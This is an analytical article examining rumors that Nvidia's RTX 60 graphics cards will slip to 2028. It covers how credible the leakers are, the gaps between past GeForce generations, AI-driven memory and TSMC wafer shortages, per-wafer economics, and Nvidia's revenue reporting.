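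Kopite7kimi doesn't say where the information comes from. The RTX 5090 post included a code, "PG144/145-SKU30", that looks like one of Nvidia's internal board numbers, so the leaker may see paperwork from Nvidia or a partner. Kepler_L2 claims to have seen internal AMD documents about RDNA 5 but has shown no images of them, according to Club386's *AMD RDNA 5 targets 3.1-3.4GHz GPU clock range, according to leak*. Tom quotes people he doesn't name. According to the page for his podcast, Moore's Law Is Dead's *Broken Silicon*, Patreon supporters make the show possible, which gives him some reason to keep publishing exclusives. The source of the 2028 date is unknown in both cases.

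### Are two leakers two pieces of evidence?

Kopite7kimi gave the same year as Kepler_L2 only days later. Their agreement makes the date much more credible if they learned it separately, but no more credible if one was repeating the other.

An example with made-up numbers shows why it matters whether leaks are independent. Suppose the odds of a 2028 launch are 1 to 1 before anyone posts, and a leaker is twice as likely to post "2028" if that date is true as if it is false. One leak then doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. A second leak from an independent source doubles them again to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second leaker only repeats the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1, however many news sites report it.

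Leakers sometimes repeat each other. In June 2020, an account called KatCorgi posted RTX 30 specifications that mirrored an earlier post by kopite7kimi. TechPowerUp noted the similarity at the time and described both as sources with a high hit rate.

Leakers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. In 2022 kopite7kimi and Moore's Law Is Dead both gave 600 watts for the RTX 4090, and a third leaker, Greymon55, suggested up to 800 watts for a faster version, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Could Very Well Be a 600-Watt Graphics Card*. The RTX 4090 used 450 watts. Tom later suggested that Nvidia had told its partners to prepare for a 600-watt card and keep it on standby. If so, the leakers could all have been describing a real plan that Nvidia then dropped, and a fourth source with access to the same plan would not have corrected the error.

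The September claims probably fall between the two cases in the example. Kopite7kimi had very likely seen the coverage of Kepler_L2's post, and added no details that would point to separate information. But Kopite7kimi also wrote that Nvidia had "postponed again", which isn't in the reports of what Kepler_L2 said, and abandoned a published date. Someone with a reputation for Nvidia leaks would have little reason to do that just because of a forum reply about both companies. The second leak therefore deserves some weight, though less than a full doubling. If both leakers heard about the same Nvidia schedule, a change to that schedule would make them both wrong.

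## Would a launch in 2028 break a two-year cycle?

Nvidia's past launches can be used to assess the 2028 date without relying on leakers. The gaps between GeForce generations have varied, and they average more than two years. Much of the coverage assumes a new generation every two years, which would make RTX 60 due in January 2027 and a 2028 launch at least 11 months late.

### The gaps since 2016

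The table gives the day on which the first card of each generation went on sale.

| Generation | First card | On sale | Days since previous generation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 10 | GTX 1080 | 27 May 2016 | – | – |
| RTX 20 | RTX 2080 | 20 September 2018 | 846 | 27.8 |
| RTX 30 | RTX 3080 | 17 September 2020 | 728 | 23.9 |
| RTX 40 | RTX 4090 | 12 October 2022 | 755 | 24.8 |
| RTX 50 | RTX 5090 and 5080 | 30 January 2025 | 841 | 27.6 |

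All five dates come from Nvidia. The GTX 1080 date is in the company's announcement, reproduced in wallstreet-online's *A Quantum Leap in Gaming*, and the RTX 2080 date is in Nvidia (2018). The RTX 3080 and RTX 4090 dates come from launch-day posts on Nvidia's website, *The GeForce RTX 3080 Is Out Now* (Burnes, 2020) and *GeForce RTX 4090 Out Now* (Burnes, 2022). The RTX 50 date is from Nvidia (2025).

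The mean gap between generations is 792.5 days, or about 26 months, the same average that TechSpot used in September. The waits for RTX 30 and RTX 40 were roughly two years, but those for RTX 20 and RTX 50 were nearly four months longer than that. At the average gap, RTX 60 would be due at the start of April 2027. In early December 2026, RTX 50 is only 22 months old, so RTX 60 isn't late yet, even by the two-year rule.

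Nvidia also tends to announce cards only a few weeks before it sells them. *Nvidia Spent Billions Making This Absurdly Powerful Graphics Processor* (Peckham, 2016) covered the GTX 1080's unveiling 20 days before the card went on sale. The RTX 2080 went on sale a month after its announcement, and the RTX 5090 went on sale 24 days after its own. The lack of an announcement so far is therefore weak evidence of a delay, since Nvidia would probably not have announced a spring 2027 launch yet either.

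### What each rumored date would mean

Counting from 30 January 2025, the rumored launch windows give these gaps:

| RTX 60 launch | Gap after RTX 50 |
|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 23 to 29 months |
| Second half of 2027 | 29 to 35 months |
| First half of 2028 | 35 to 41 months |
| Second half of 2028 | 41 to 47 months |

Any launch after 26 May 2027 would make this the longest gap between generations since 2016. Kopite7kimi's original window, the second half of 2027, fell after that date, so the two-year pattern already looked likely to break in January, eight months before the articles about a broken cycle.

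Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60 GPUs could take close to 1,000 days* reported this at the time but understated the margin. Its table starts the second half of 2027 on 1 June, which makes the gap only six days longer than the previous longest. The second half starts on 1 July, so the margin is at least 36 days. The site's day counts are also one higher than those above, apparently because it counts both the first and the last day. The headline's figure of close to 1,000 days is based on the writer's guess that the cards would arrive closer to the last quarter of 2027.

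A 2028 launch would still be a much bigger break than one in late 2027. All four gaps in the first table are within about two months of their mean. A card released on 1 July 2027 would be three months beyond the mean, which could just be a slow generation. A card released on 1 January 2028 would be nine months beyond the mean and seven months beyond the longest gap. Four gaps are a small sample, but a 2028 launch would clearly break the pattern.

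Launch history alone favors the rumor Andreadis reported in September, of a launch in the first half of 2027, because only that window overlaps with the gaps between past launches. But launch history wouldn't be the right test if Nvidia's circumstances have changed since 2025, because an average of past gaps doesn't account for a new shortage.

Nvidia may have planned a longer cycle from the start. Early in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Report claims Nvidia will not be releasing any new RTX gaming GPUs* cited a claim by The Information, an American technology news site, that mass production of RTX 60 had been due to begin at the end of 2027 and had then slipped. The Commercial Times may have been repeating this claim in November. On that plan, the wait after RTX 50 would have been about three years even without a delay. If the claim is right, the memory shortage can explain the slip, but not necessarily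 the whole three-year gap.

### "Decade-long" and "the longest in 20 years"

The launches in the first table span less than nine years, and only two of the four gaps between them are close to two years. They don't show the "decade-long 2-year GeForce cadence" that a 2028 launch would break, according to the headline of TweakTown's September article. Nvidia released new generations more often before 2016. The GTX 900 cards came out in September 2014, 20 months before GTX 10. From the first GeForce card in October 1999 to the GTX 1080, Nvidia started a new generation about every 13 months on average, excluding two lines that consisted mostly of renamed cards for PC makers.

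The two-year cycle is fairly recent and was never very exact. The gaps between launches had already grown well before the current AI boom, and one that ended in 2018 lasted 28 months. A gap of that length can therefore happen without AI demand, but a gap of 35 months or more would be new.

GamesRadar+ wrote that a 2028 launch would mean the longest gap between generations in 20 years. Counted by product name, that is correct, and the gap would also be the longest since the GeForce brand began, because no gap before 2016 reached two years. A launch in late 2027 would also set that record, though TechSpot (2026) described it in January as only "one of the longest generation gaps in the history of GeForce".

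The answer changes if a generation means a new architecture. Nvidia used its Tesla architecture for three numbered generations, from GeForce 8 in late 2006 to GeForce 200. Fermi replaced it in the spring of 2010, about 41 months after Tesla's debut. By that measure, RTX 60 would have to arrive in the second half of 2028 to set a record for the longest gap between architectures. Product generations seem the better measure for buyers, who got faster cards during the Tesla years even though the design changed little.

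According to OC3D's *Nvidia delays next-gen RTX 60 series GPUs to 2028, report claims*, RTX 50 could have the longest product lifespan in Nvidia's history if the Super refresh never appears. The claim holds if "lifespan" means time as the newest generation. But cards often stay in production after their successors arrive, and Nvidia didn't discontinue the RTX 20 line until November 2022, more than four years after its launch.

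### The data center calendar

Nvidia has promised its data center customers a new product every year. In March 2025 it scheduled Rubin for 2026, an enlarged version called Rubin Ultra for 2027, and the next architecture, Feynman, for 2028.

A reported delay has put that calendar in some doubt. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Kyber, the rack Nvidia designed for Rubin Ultra, would be delayed by more than 12 months to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). Kyber holds 144 GPUs, against 72 in the current Rubin racks. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) adds that SemiAnalysis blamed problems with the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack, and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

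Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* that Nvidia denied a delay and said its "chip roadmap" was intact. That could be true even if the Kyber rack is late, because Rubin Ultra chips could still arrive in 2027 and go into an older type of rack. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems a week later but did not address the Kyber reports. Neither Nvidia's denial nor the reported Kyber delay moves Feynman out of 2028.

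Nvidia's yearly data center releases differ less from its gaming schedule than they seem to, because some are upgrades rather than new architectures. Rubin Ultra, for example, upgrades Rubin much as a Super refresh upgrades existing gaming cards. Nvidia's new data center architectures arrive about two years apart: Blackwell in 2024, Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028. GeForce roughly kept up with that pace until RTX 50. If it got a new architecture only every three years, it would fall another generation behind every six years unless Nvidia skipped an architecture for gaming.

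If RTX 60 uses Rubin and arrives in 2028, gamers would get the architecture in the year its data center successor is due. They have not had to wait so long for a new architecture before. Nvidia introduced Pascal with a data center product in April 2016 and sold the GTX 1080 the following month. In 2020, the RTX 3080 followed Ampere's data center launch by four months. Rubin racks had shipped by mid-November 2026, so a gaming version in 2028 would follow by at least 13 months and possibly by more than two years.

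### The Volta precedent

Nvidia has separated its data center and gaming lines before. It put an architecture called Volta on its public roadmap in 2013 and announced the first Volta product, a data center GPU, in May 2017. Volta introduced tensor cores, circuits that speed up the matrix multiplications in neural networks. Nvidia never released a Volta generation of GeForce gaming cards. The closest product was the Titan V of December 2017, which cost $2,999 and was aimed mainly at researchers.

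GeForce went straight from Pascal to Turing, the architecture of the RTX 20 cards, which arrived 16 months after the first Volta announcement. The 846 days between the Pascal and Turing launches are the longest gap in the table. A new data center architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a gaming version will follow soon, or at all, and that was already true when Nvidia's AI business was far smaller.

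Nvidia's data center and gaming lines shared an architecture again with Ampere. They split again in 2022, when data centers got Hopper and gamers got Ada Lovelace, the architecture of RTX 40. Both lines then moved to Blackwell.

Volta is an imperfect precedent for a late Rubin card, because gamers who waited until 2018 got a newer design than the one in data centers. It kept Volta's tensor cores and added hardware for ray tracing. A Rubin card in 2028 would instead give gamers the older data center design.

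## How can AI data centers hold up a gaming card?

AI accelerators and gaming cards use different memory and dies, but the parts come from the same few factories. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the memory for both, and TSMC makes the processors. New factories take years to build, so a large AI order can leave less for other buyers. The effect on gaming cards is strong for memory and close to zero for advanced packaging. For wafers, it depends on which manufacturing process the chips use.

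### GDDR7 and HBM come from the same wafers

GDDR7 and HBM are both types of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Each HBM stack has several DRAM dies, often 8 or 12, connected vertically through the silicon. A finished GDDR7 chip can't be turned into HBM, but manufacturers decide how much factory space each product gets. The market research firm IDC (2025) called this a "zero-sum game", in which a wafer used for an Nvidia accelerator's HBM is unavailable for a phone or laptop. That wafer is also unavailable for a graphics card's GDDR7.

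HBM also needs more silicon per gigabyte, partly because its vertical connections take up space. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, the version before HBM4, took about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity. At that ratio, the 288 GB in one Rubin accelerator takes as much wafer area as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 54 gaming cards with 16 GB each. A rack of 72 accelerators would use the memory of almost 3,900 cards. The true numbers are probably lower because GDDR7 is less dense than DDR5, but a few racks still matter to the supply of gaming memory.

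The ratio will probably get worse. Samsung said on its October earnings call that the dies in the next two versions of HBM would be larger and need many more layers of wiring, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*, a report for the Korean site inews24. Each wafer Samsung moves to HBM will then take more ordinary memory from the rest of the market than it does today.

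Memory prices have risen accordingly. IDC (2026) wrote in August that DRAM and flash storage cost phone makers more than four times as much as a year earlier. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gave a price of $20 per GDDR7 graphics memory module the same month. If that refers to the usual 2 GB chip, the memory costs $10 per gigabyte, or $320 for the 32 GB in an RTX 5090.

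HBM is much more expensive than GDDR7. Wccftech's *First-Ever RTX 50 Series Card Spotted With Micron GDDR7 Memory Chips* links to a warning from the research firm Bernstein that HBM4 would triple in price to $53 per gigabyte, over five times GDDR7's $10. HBM uses about three times as much silicon per gigabyte, so this works out to about $18 for the wafer area needed for a gigabyte of ordinary memory. HBM would still bring in more money per wafer than GDDR7, though the manufacturer also has to pay for stacking and testing.

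Memory makers may therefore no longer earn more from AI. On its September earnings call, Micron said that steep increases in HBM prices for 2027 were narrowing the gap in gross margin with conventional DRAM (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*, Wallstreetcn). Conventional DRAM evidently has the higher margin. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* adds that the company's consumer unit was the only one to ship less memory that quarter. Since Micron supplied less consumer memory despite that margin, something other than the quarter's margin must determine how it allocates its wafers.

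### Long contracts tie up the supply

Long-term memory contracts are a large part of the answer. Micron has signed 26 with major customers, covering about $150 billion of future sales. These customers must pay even if they don't take the memory, and they have committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits. Customers have already reserved more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and some of the contracts run until 2031.

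SK Hynix has agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years. These agreements cover over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani (2026), in *SK Hynix says the memory-chip shortage will last until 2030*. On its earnings call, the company said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation, and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

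In July, Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, wrote that Samsung was moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. By October, 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]* described that share as a target for 2030. Samsung had signed ten large customers and was negotiating with ten more, and its HBM for 2027 was already sold out.

IDC estimated in December that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the industry's available DRAM and flash capacity (reported in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, Android Authority). Not all of that half goes to AI, since Samsung's contract customers include phone, car and network equipment companies. But gaming cards have to share the rest with most of the world's phones, PCs and consoles.

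Nvidia, however, is better placed to secure memory than a small phone maker. It is one of the biggest buyers of HBM, has plenty of cash for deposits, and could reserve GDDR7 for 2028 the way cloud companies reserve memory for their servers. The shortage limits the RTX 60 only if Nvidia hasn't reserved enough or finds the price too high.

### How long will the shortage last?

Most forecasts have it continuing into 2028:

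| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Samsung | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 |
| September 2026 | Sigmaintell | Gap between supply and demand narrows significantly in 2027 |
| September 2026 | Micron | Fiscal 2027 and 2028 much tighter than fiscal 2026 |
| October 2026 | SK Hynix | Shortage until 2030 |
| October 2026 | Samsung | Supply still tight in 2028 |
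| December 2026 | IDC | Supply limited through 2027, relief in the second half of 2028 |

The three manufacturers stand to benefit from forecasts of a long shortage. A customer who expects the shortage to last until 2030 is more likely to sign a five-year contract and pay a deposit. The shortage has also greatly increased profits. Samsung made $80.5 billion in a single quarter, according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung rake in a record $80.5* (2026), and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) gives Micron's gross margin as 87%.

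But Samsung also gave a physical reason that is harder to dismiss. Although the industry will spend much more on equipment and buildings in 2027, new factories take so long to build and start up that this spending will add little to output in 2028. Supply is still growing, but too slowly. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow 16% in 2026, which it considered low by historical standards, and SK Hynix expects the market to grow by around 25% in 2027.

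Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reported the main dissenting forecast. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects new DRAM capacity and shifting demand to ease the shortage in 2027, and sees a possible downturn in 2029. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If it did, memory could become plentiful much sooner than the manufacturers expect, although customers with take-or-pay contracts would still owe them money.

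If IDC or SK Hynix is right, delaying the RTX 60 to early 2028 wouldn't avoid the memory shortage. If Nvidia were simply waiting for cheap memory, IDC's forecast would suggest a launch at the very end of 2028 or later, and SK Hynix's would suggest one in the next decade. A launch in early 2028 would make sense on Sigmaintell's forecast, or if Nvidia were waiting for something else.

### The scarce 3 GB chips

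GDDR7 comes in 2 GB and 3 GB chips. The larger chip lets Nvidia add 50% more memory without changing the GPU or its bus. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* that the 3 GB chip cost two to three times as much as the 2 GB chip, or 33 to 100% more per gigabyte. The RTX 50 Super cards need the 3 GB chips, and Nvidia reportedly told a board partner not to release a finished Super card, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* (2026). Silva mentions both the chips' price and a shortage of them in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly delayed due to GDDR7 pricing*.

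TrendForce reports that all three big manufacturers now offer 3 GB GDDR7 chips, so the technology itself isn't the obstacle. But Nvidia's professional cards use a lot of these chips. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory, which takes 32 of them, as many as four 24 GB gaming cards would need. So even within GDDR7, gamers compete with customers who use the memory for AI and pay more for it.

RTX 60 could run into the same problem. The leaked memory sizes assume 2 GB chips, but in September TweakTown's *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7 used in GeForce RTX 50* (2026) suggested that Micron, one of the three suppliers, had dropped them. This would have a limited effect because Nvidia has mostly used Samsung and SK Hynix chips in the RTX 50 cards. If those two also dropped the 2 GB chip before 2028, a top card with a 512-bit bus would need at least 48 GB. Based on the July price ratio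 and the August price of $20, that memory would cost $640 to $960, compared with $320 for 32 GB today. Nvidia could instead narrow the bus to use fewer chips, but it would have to decide this before finishing the design.

### Rubin needs TSMC's newer wafers

RTX 40 and RTX 50 use TSMC's 4N process, which belongs to its 5-nanometer family. The data center version of Blackwell uses the same family, so in 2025 Nvidia's gaming and AI chips competed for much the same production lines. The data center version of Rubin has moved to N3P. As Nvidia's largest customers switch to Rubin, they need fewer of the older wafers, and Nvidia can keep making RTX 50 dies without reducing Rubin production.

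If the leaks about a 3-nanometer process are right, the dies for a gaming Rubin card would come from the same family of production lines as the AI accelerators, and probably from the same lines. Nvidia's gaming business, which now uses older capacity, would then compete with its AI business for the newest capacity. Nvidia would have to decide whether to use each wafer for gaming or AI, or persuade TSMC to sell it more wafers, which other companies also want for phones, PCs and their own AI chips.

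There is some competition for the older lines too. TSMC said in 2024 that it was converting some 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production, and Blackwell accelerators are still on sale. Tom's Hardware cited higher TSMC wafer prices as one reason for the rise in RTX 50 prices in August. Continuing with RTX 50 lets Nvidia avoid a conflict over 3-nanometer wafers, but the older wafers may still be expensive.

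Nvidia could go back to Samsung, which made the RTX 30 dies, but that probably wouldn't bring the launch forward. Samsung expects orders for its processes of 8 nanometers and below to exceed capacity in 2027, with about half of its contract chipmaking revenue coming from AI and other high-performance computing. Nvidia would also have to lay out the chips again for a different process.

### Gaming cards don't need advanced packaging

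An accelerator's dies and HBM stacks have to sit very close together, with thousands of fine connections between them. TSMC places them on a shared layer of silicon or similar material, a technique it calls CoWoS. This step has been a bottleneck for AI chips for years.

Gaming cards don't use advanced packaging. Their GPU is a single die in a conventional package, and the GDDR7 memory chips are far enough away for an ordinary circuit board to connect them. A shortage of advanced packaging therefore can't delay RTX 60 directly. It might even help a little, because Nvidia can't use processor wafers for accelerators if TSMC can't package them.

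The supply of HBM has a similar effect. SK Hynix said that some customers were moving from stacks of 12 dies to stacks of 8 to build more accelerators from a limited amount of HBM. If HBM limits how many accelerators Nvidia can build, extra 3-nanometer wafers won't raise that number, and Nvidia could use those wafers for gaming with little effect on its AI business. It would still need GDDR7, however, and would have to outbid TSMC's other customers for the wafers.

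### What is one wafer worth?

GB202, the die in the RTX 5090, is a convenient example because Nvidia also uses it in the RTX PRO 6000. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer of diameter *d*, where each die has area *S*, is:

π(*d*/2)² / *S* − π*d* / √(2*S*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a wafer 300 mm in diameter and a die of 750 square millimeters, this gives 94 minus 24, or about 70 candidate dies. Some will have defects, and the RTX 5090 can use dies with more faulty SMs than the workstation card can, but the calculation includes all 70 for both cards.

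| | RTX 5090 at launch | RTX PRO 6000 at launch | RTX 5090, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,999 | about $8,500 | $7,000–9,000 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 32 GB |
| Sales value per wafer | $140,000 | $595,000 | $490,000–630,000 |
| Sales value per GB | $62 | $89 | $219–281 |

At launch prices, a wafer of workstation cards sells for 4.25 times as much as a wafer of gaming cards. Per gigabyte of memory, the workstation card sells for only 1.4 times as much, because it uses three times as much memory. AI pays better either way, but a company short of wafers would have a much stronger reason to favor the workstation card than a company short of memory.

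The September prices that TechSpot reported change the result. An RTX 5090 at $7,000 to $9,000 brings in about as much per wafer as the RTX PRO 6000 did at launch, and 2.5 to 3.2 times as much per gigabyte of memory. The workstation card has probably become more expensive too, but it would have to sell for $21,000 to $27,000 to match the RTX 5090 per gigabyte. If Nvidia received these retail prices and memory were its only limit, it should be making as many gaming cards as it could sell.

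Nvidia doesn't receive the full retail price, because board partners, distributors and shops can each add a margin. The RTX 5090 now costs $5,000 to $7,000 more than at launch. Memory accounts for little of that increase, since the card's sixteen memory chips cost about $320 in total at the August price and would cost less than $1,000 even if that price tripled.

Nvidia has taken some of the rest. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year*, reported that the third increase, in July, was up to 30%. If all three increases had been 30% and had carried through in full to the retail price, the RTX 5090 would cost about $4,400, leaving at least $2,600 of a $7,000 price unexplained. Later increases by Nvidia or higher costs elsewhere could account for part of that, but much of it probably goes to distributors, shops and resellers. Saleem writes that shelves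 were empty as rumors of the July increase spread, and anyone with cards in stock can charge more when they are scarce.

This matters for the delay because Nvidia's incentive to make gaming cards depends on its own share of what buyers pay. Street prices are high enough to show that people would pay Nvidia more, and its repeated price increases suggest it has noticed, but a wafer of gaming chips may still earn Nvidia less than a wafer of workstation chips.

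Even the best gaming figure is far below what a wafer of Rubin accelerators brings in. Each accelerator has two dies near the maximum printable size, so a wafer holds enough dies for about 30 accelerators, before defects. Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million for a rack of 72 is $126,000 per accelerator, or $3.8 million per wafer. The rack price also covers HBM, other processors, networking and cooling, so much of that $3.8 million isn't for the GPU dies. But even half of it would be three times the value of a wafer of RTX 5090s sold at $9,000 each. If 3-nanometer wafers are what limits Nvidia, a Rubin GeForce card would be a worse use of them at any plausible gaming price.

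### Rubin CPX and the demand for GDDR7

Nvidia nearly created a much larger data center market for gaming memory. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a chip for running trained AI models, with 128 GB of GDDR7, as much as four RTX 5090s have. Nvidia planned racks with 144 of these chips, so each rack would have used as much GDDR7 as 576 RTX 5090s.

HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 6090?* said Nvidia would very likely use the CPX die in a gaming card too. The die needed no advanced packaging, and some commentators saw graphics circuits in Nvidia's picture of it, though the picture may have been only an illustration. Nvidia planned to launch CPX at the end of 2026, and HWCooling expected the gaming card around the same time or in early 2027.

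By September 2026, Nvidia had switched its planned CPX from GDDR7 to HBM4, with release due in early 2027, according to Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* in Hardwareluxx. The switch would remove a major future buyer of GDDR7, but it might not leave more memory for gaming cards, because HBM is made from the same manufacturers' wafers and needs more wafer area for the same capacity. If the new version also had 128 GB, its memory would take up about three times as much wafer area at Micron's 2024 ratio, leaving less room for GDDR7 production. The RTX PRO cards would also keep using GDDR7 for AI work.

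The change could also affect the RTX 60 schedule, because a CPX with HBM4 is unlikely to share a die with a gaming card. The circuits that connect a GPU to its memory are part of the die, and HBM4 needs different circuits from GDDR7. If HWCooling was right about the original plan, Nvidia has lost a data center product that would have helped pay for the largest gaming chip's design and given the company a reason to finish the chip in 2026. That would fit kopite7kimi's "postponed again", but neither leaker has mentioned CPX as a cause.

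### A shortage or a choice?

Headlines about the delay tend to merge two explanations. In one, Nvidia wants to sell RTX 60 cards but can't get enough memory at a workable price. In the other, it could get the parts but prefers to use its money, wafers and engineers for AI. In September, TechSpot pointed to Nvidia's choice in one article and to the memory shortage in another five days later.

A memory shortage explains why graphics cards would be scarce and expensive better than it explains why a new generation would be late. If the leaked specifications are roughly right, the top RTX 60 card would use as much memory as the RTX 5090, and the next two would use 25% and 33% more than their predecessors. Nvidia could respond to the shortage by making fewer cards, as it reportedly planned to do with RTX 50. Insider Gaming's *Nvidia Reportedly Cutting RTX 50 Series Production In 2026* relayed a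 claim that supply would fall by 30 to 40% compared with the first half of 2025. A faster GPU would also let Nvidia charge more per gigabyte of memory, which is a reason to launch a new generation during a shortage.

The shortage could still move the date. Nvidia has to build up stock before a launch, and every memory chip it saves for RTX 60 is one it can't sell on an RTX 50 card. It may also not want to set an official price while memory costs are rising this fast. But these seem like reasons for a delay of months, and they would be odd reasons to choose 2028 if Nvidia believes its suppliers' forecasts.

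The competition for 3-nanometer wafers explains the date better, because a new generation needs those wafers and RTX 50 doesn't. Nvidia also has more control over this constraint, because it decides how to divide its share of TSMC's limited capacity. It is partly responsible for the memory shortage too, since its accelerators are a major reason manufacturers make so much HBM.

Comparing Nvidia with AMD gives a rough indication of whether a shortage forced the delay or Nvidia chose it. AMD buys from the same memory makers and also depends on TSMC, yet Kepler_L2 still expected one of its new gaming chips in 2027. If AMD does launch a competitive card that year, it will be hard to believe that the shortage was severe enough to rule out any new gaming generation, and Nvidia's wait will look more like a choice. But AMD sells far fewer gaming cards, so it could find enough memory for a launch even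 if Nvidia could not find enough for one of its usual size.

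## Do Nvidia's accounts and statements show that gaming comes second?

Nvidia's accounts show a clear reason to put AI first. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue, or 93%. The remaining $8.2 billion came from its Edge Computing category, which includes GeForce cards and a good deal else. These figures don't show that Nvidia has decided to delay RTX 60.

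### Where the gaming figures went

Nvidia (2026) stopped reporting gaming separately in its results of 20 May 2026, which covered the quarter to 26 April. Gaming is now part of Edge Computing, which covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, cars, robots and mobile phone base stations that run AI. Nvidia previously had four categories outside data centers: gaming, professional visualization (mostly workstation cards), automotive, and a small remainder. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* adds up these four for earlier quarters to match the new combined figure.

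An analyst from Morgan Stanley asked about the change on that day's earnings call. In FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang replied, "we wanted you to understand our business better," and talked about the many places where AI runs. His examples of the "edge" were self-driving cars, robots and factory computers, with no mention of games. The change gave investors a new breakdown of data center customers but removed the gaming figure.

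Nvidia's last full-year figure for gaming revenue is $16.0 billion, for the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026). The figure includes laptop GPUs and console chips as well as graphics cards.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

The table shows the last five years for which Nvidia reported gaming separately. The figures before fiscal 2026 come from its earlier annual results.

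| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Gaming | Data center | Total | Gaming's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | $10.6 billion | $26.9 billion | 46% |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion | $60.9 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $115.2 billion | $130.5 billion | 9% |
| 2026 | $16.0 billion | $193.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 7% |

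Nvidia's data center business first brought in more revenue than gaming in the quarter to July 2020. Gaming regained the lead a quarter later, when the RTX 30 cards came out. In the quarter to 1 May 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, data centers took the lead for good, with $3.75 billion in revenue to gaming's $3.62 billion.

Gaming revenue fell 27% in fiscal 2023 as pandemic demand faded and cryptocurrency miners stopped buying cards. It then rose 77% over the next three years, reaching a record in fiscal 2026, but its share of Nvidia's revenue shrank because data center revenue grew almost thirteenfold. Someone who saw only gaming's 7% share might miss this growth and conclude that Nvidia was giving up on gaming.

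Gaming's shrinking share of revenue is also a poor explanation for a delay. The share had already fallen to 9% in the year before Nvidia launched RTX 50 and has since fallen only to 7%, yet the next generation would take at least seven months longer than the last.

### Is gaming still growing?

Outsiders can no longer tell whether gaming comes second. Edge Computing, the category that includes gaming, had revenue of $6.4 billion in the April quarter, $7.2 billion in the July quarter and $8.2 billion in the October quarter, according to Nvidia (2026). The October figure was up 42% from about $5.8 billion for the same products a year earlier. Alpha Spread lists gaming revenue of $4.3 billion for that earlier quarter, so gaming made up about three quarters of the category then.

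Most of the category's growth has probably come from outside gaming. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November earnings call, attributes the growth to business demand for Blackwell workstations and to "physical AI", Nvidia's term for AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. If gaming revenue has stayed at $4.3 billion, revenue from everything else in the category has grown from $1.5 billion to $3.9 billion. If everything else has stayed flat instead, gaming has grown by more than half.

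Nvidia's revenue from PCs, consoles and workstations can't be worked out by subtracting physical AI revenue from Edge Computing revenue. Nvidia expects more than $25 billion from physical AI this fiscal year, while Edge Computing brought in $21.8 billion in the first nine months. If all the physical AI revenue belonged to Edge Computing, only a few billion dollars would be left for PCs, consoles and workstations over the whole year. Nvidia presumably counts much of the physical AI revenue under data centers, where customers train the models for their robots and cars.

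Revenue is also a weak guide to how many cards Nvidia sells. Prices had risen three times by July, so Nvidia could sell fewer GeForce cards than a year ago and still report more gaming revenue.

### What executives said about gaming and memory

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the May call that "consumer demand fell modestly due to higher memory and system prices". By her account, memory hurt gaming by making people less willing to buy, whereas most coverage of the delay is about Nvidia being unable to get enough memory. Weak demand could be a reason to delay a new generation, which would have to sell at today's memory prices, but it could equally be a reason to release one sooner, because new cards are the usual way to get people buying again.

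The highlights of Nvidia's May results still included gaming, with a preview of DLSS 5, software that uses a neural network to improve a game's images. Nvidia called it its "most significant graphics breakthrough since ray tracing in 2018". In August the highlights for Edge Computing began with a chip for Windows PCs and went on to workstations, cars and robots, but left out gaming, as Andreadis (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*.

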